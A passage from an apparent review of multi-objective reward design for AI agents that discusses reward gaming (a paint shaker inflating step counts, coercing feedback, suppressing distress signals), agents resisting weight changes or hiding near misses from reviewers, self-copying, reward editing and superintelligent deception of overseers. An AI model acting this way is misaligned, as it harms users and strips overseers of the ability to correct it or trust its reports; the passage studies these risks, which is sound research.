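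- *Two unlimited goals*: the model divides up to 10 units per step between two running totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance.

In the last task, a model that put everything into the first goal would, after 20 steps, be earning about 3 points a step from it and losing 94 for the imbalance. Good behaviour and a good score never conflict in these tasks, so the model can't gain by gaming the rewards.

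The models succeeded throughout some runs. In many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then pushed a level far beyond its target, pursued one objective and neglected the other, or repeated themselves pointlessly. These failures began long before the history of the run filled the context window. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the failures resemble those of a runaway maximiser.

As another explanation, the researchers suggest that the models were copying their own earlier actions. A model that has raised its consumption several times in a row may continue the pattern without maximising anything. Both were small models from 2024, neither had trained on these rewards, and the researchers identified the failures partly by reading the logs. The results are therefore evidence that showing a language model separate rewards doesn't ensure that it will balance them, but they are weak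 evidence about agents trained with a multi-objective method.

### Gaming several rewards at once

Byrnes objects that an agent could game every signal in Silver and Sutton's user-guided reward. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. If feedback is part of the reward, the agent could force people to give good feedback. Byrnes pictures the network that computes this reward as choosing weights for a hundred signals, and argues that a clever way of choosing doesn't help if every weighting leads to dangerous behaviour.

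Most of this applies equally to vector rewards. An agent that receives heart rate, sleep and steps separately still depends on the same three sensors. Its users can choose a different utility function, but the alternatives have the same problems. Adding a safety objective doesn't obviously solve them either. Byrnes considers an agent that must maximise paperclips without causing any signals of human distress, and expects it to look for ways to suppress the signals.

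Smith and colleagues suggest that several objectives might still help, because the agent puts less pressure on each measure if the measures are only loosely related and none can dominate. Suppose the paint shaker raises the step count from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Under a weighted sum, the reward for steps becomes 100 times larger, but under the soft rule it rises only from 9.2 to 13.8. A heart monitor might also show that the user was asleep at the time. Smith and colleagues did not test this idea directly, and it offers less protection against an agent that can fool all the sensors together.

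Experiments with language models offer evidence on both sides. Umer and colleagues' monitor prevented a late decline in quality, and it works only because the scores are separate. Liu and colleagues' rule for short answers ensured that a model gained nothing from a short wrong one. But separate scores did not prevent the needless refusals that Lee and colleagues traced to a faulty harmlessness score.

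Separate rewards therefore seem most useful against gaming when an action that exploits one reward also affects another, or when somebody is watching the individual scores. An overseer who saw a million steps recorded alongside a resting pulse would know that something was wrong, but a single combined score could hide the mismatch.

### When an agent can resist correction

The review-and-adjust cycle resembles what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change something and try again. Byrnes thinks this works well now and will keep working for some time, but it fails once an agent can plan well enough to treat its developers' intervention as an obstacle.

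An agent could have a reason to resist a change to its weights. Suppose the robot puts 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety, which makes route A worth 7. If the overseers reverse the weights, it will take route B, which is worth 3 by its present weights, so every delivery after the change will be 4 points worse by that measure. A robot that maximises its present utility and understands this would do better to prevent the change.

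Today's preference-conditioned agents have little opportunity to learn such behaviour, because the training program usually picks the weights at random, regardless of what the agent does. This could change if the weights depend on the agent's conduct. For example, if each near miss leads to a review and more weight on safety, a robot whose current weights favour speed could gain by hiding near misses.

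Byrnes raises a further problem, *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent judges its plans by the values it has learned, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations even if the reward is right. Normally the reward corrects the values after the agent acts, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward. Learning a separate value for each objective doesn't prevent this, since any of those values can be wrong.

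Byrnes's warning is about future agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning than the language models of 2025 do. When a reader asked about the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3, Byrnes called it a minor problem that companies could train away, since lying and cheating are as easy to penalise as wrong answers in mathematics.

Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent AI might want to deceive its overseers and be very good at it, or that its reasoning might be too complex for people to follow. They concede that a multi-objective design will not necessarily make a superhuman AI manageable, but they think it better to attempt oversight than not, and expect such a design to be more transparent than a single-objective one. Overseers of present multi-objective agents can read the value of each objective directly from the network's output. It is less certain that a superhuman agent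 would still use those values to make its plans.
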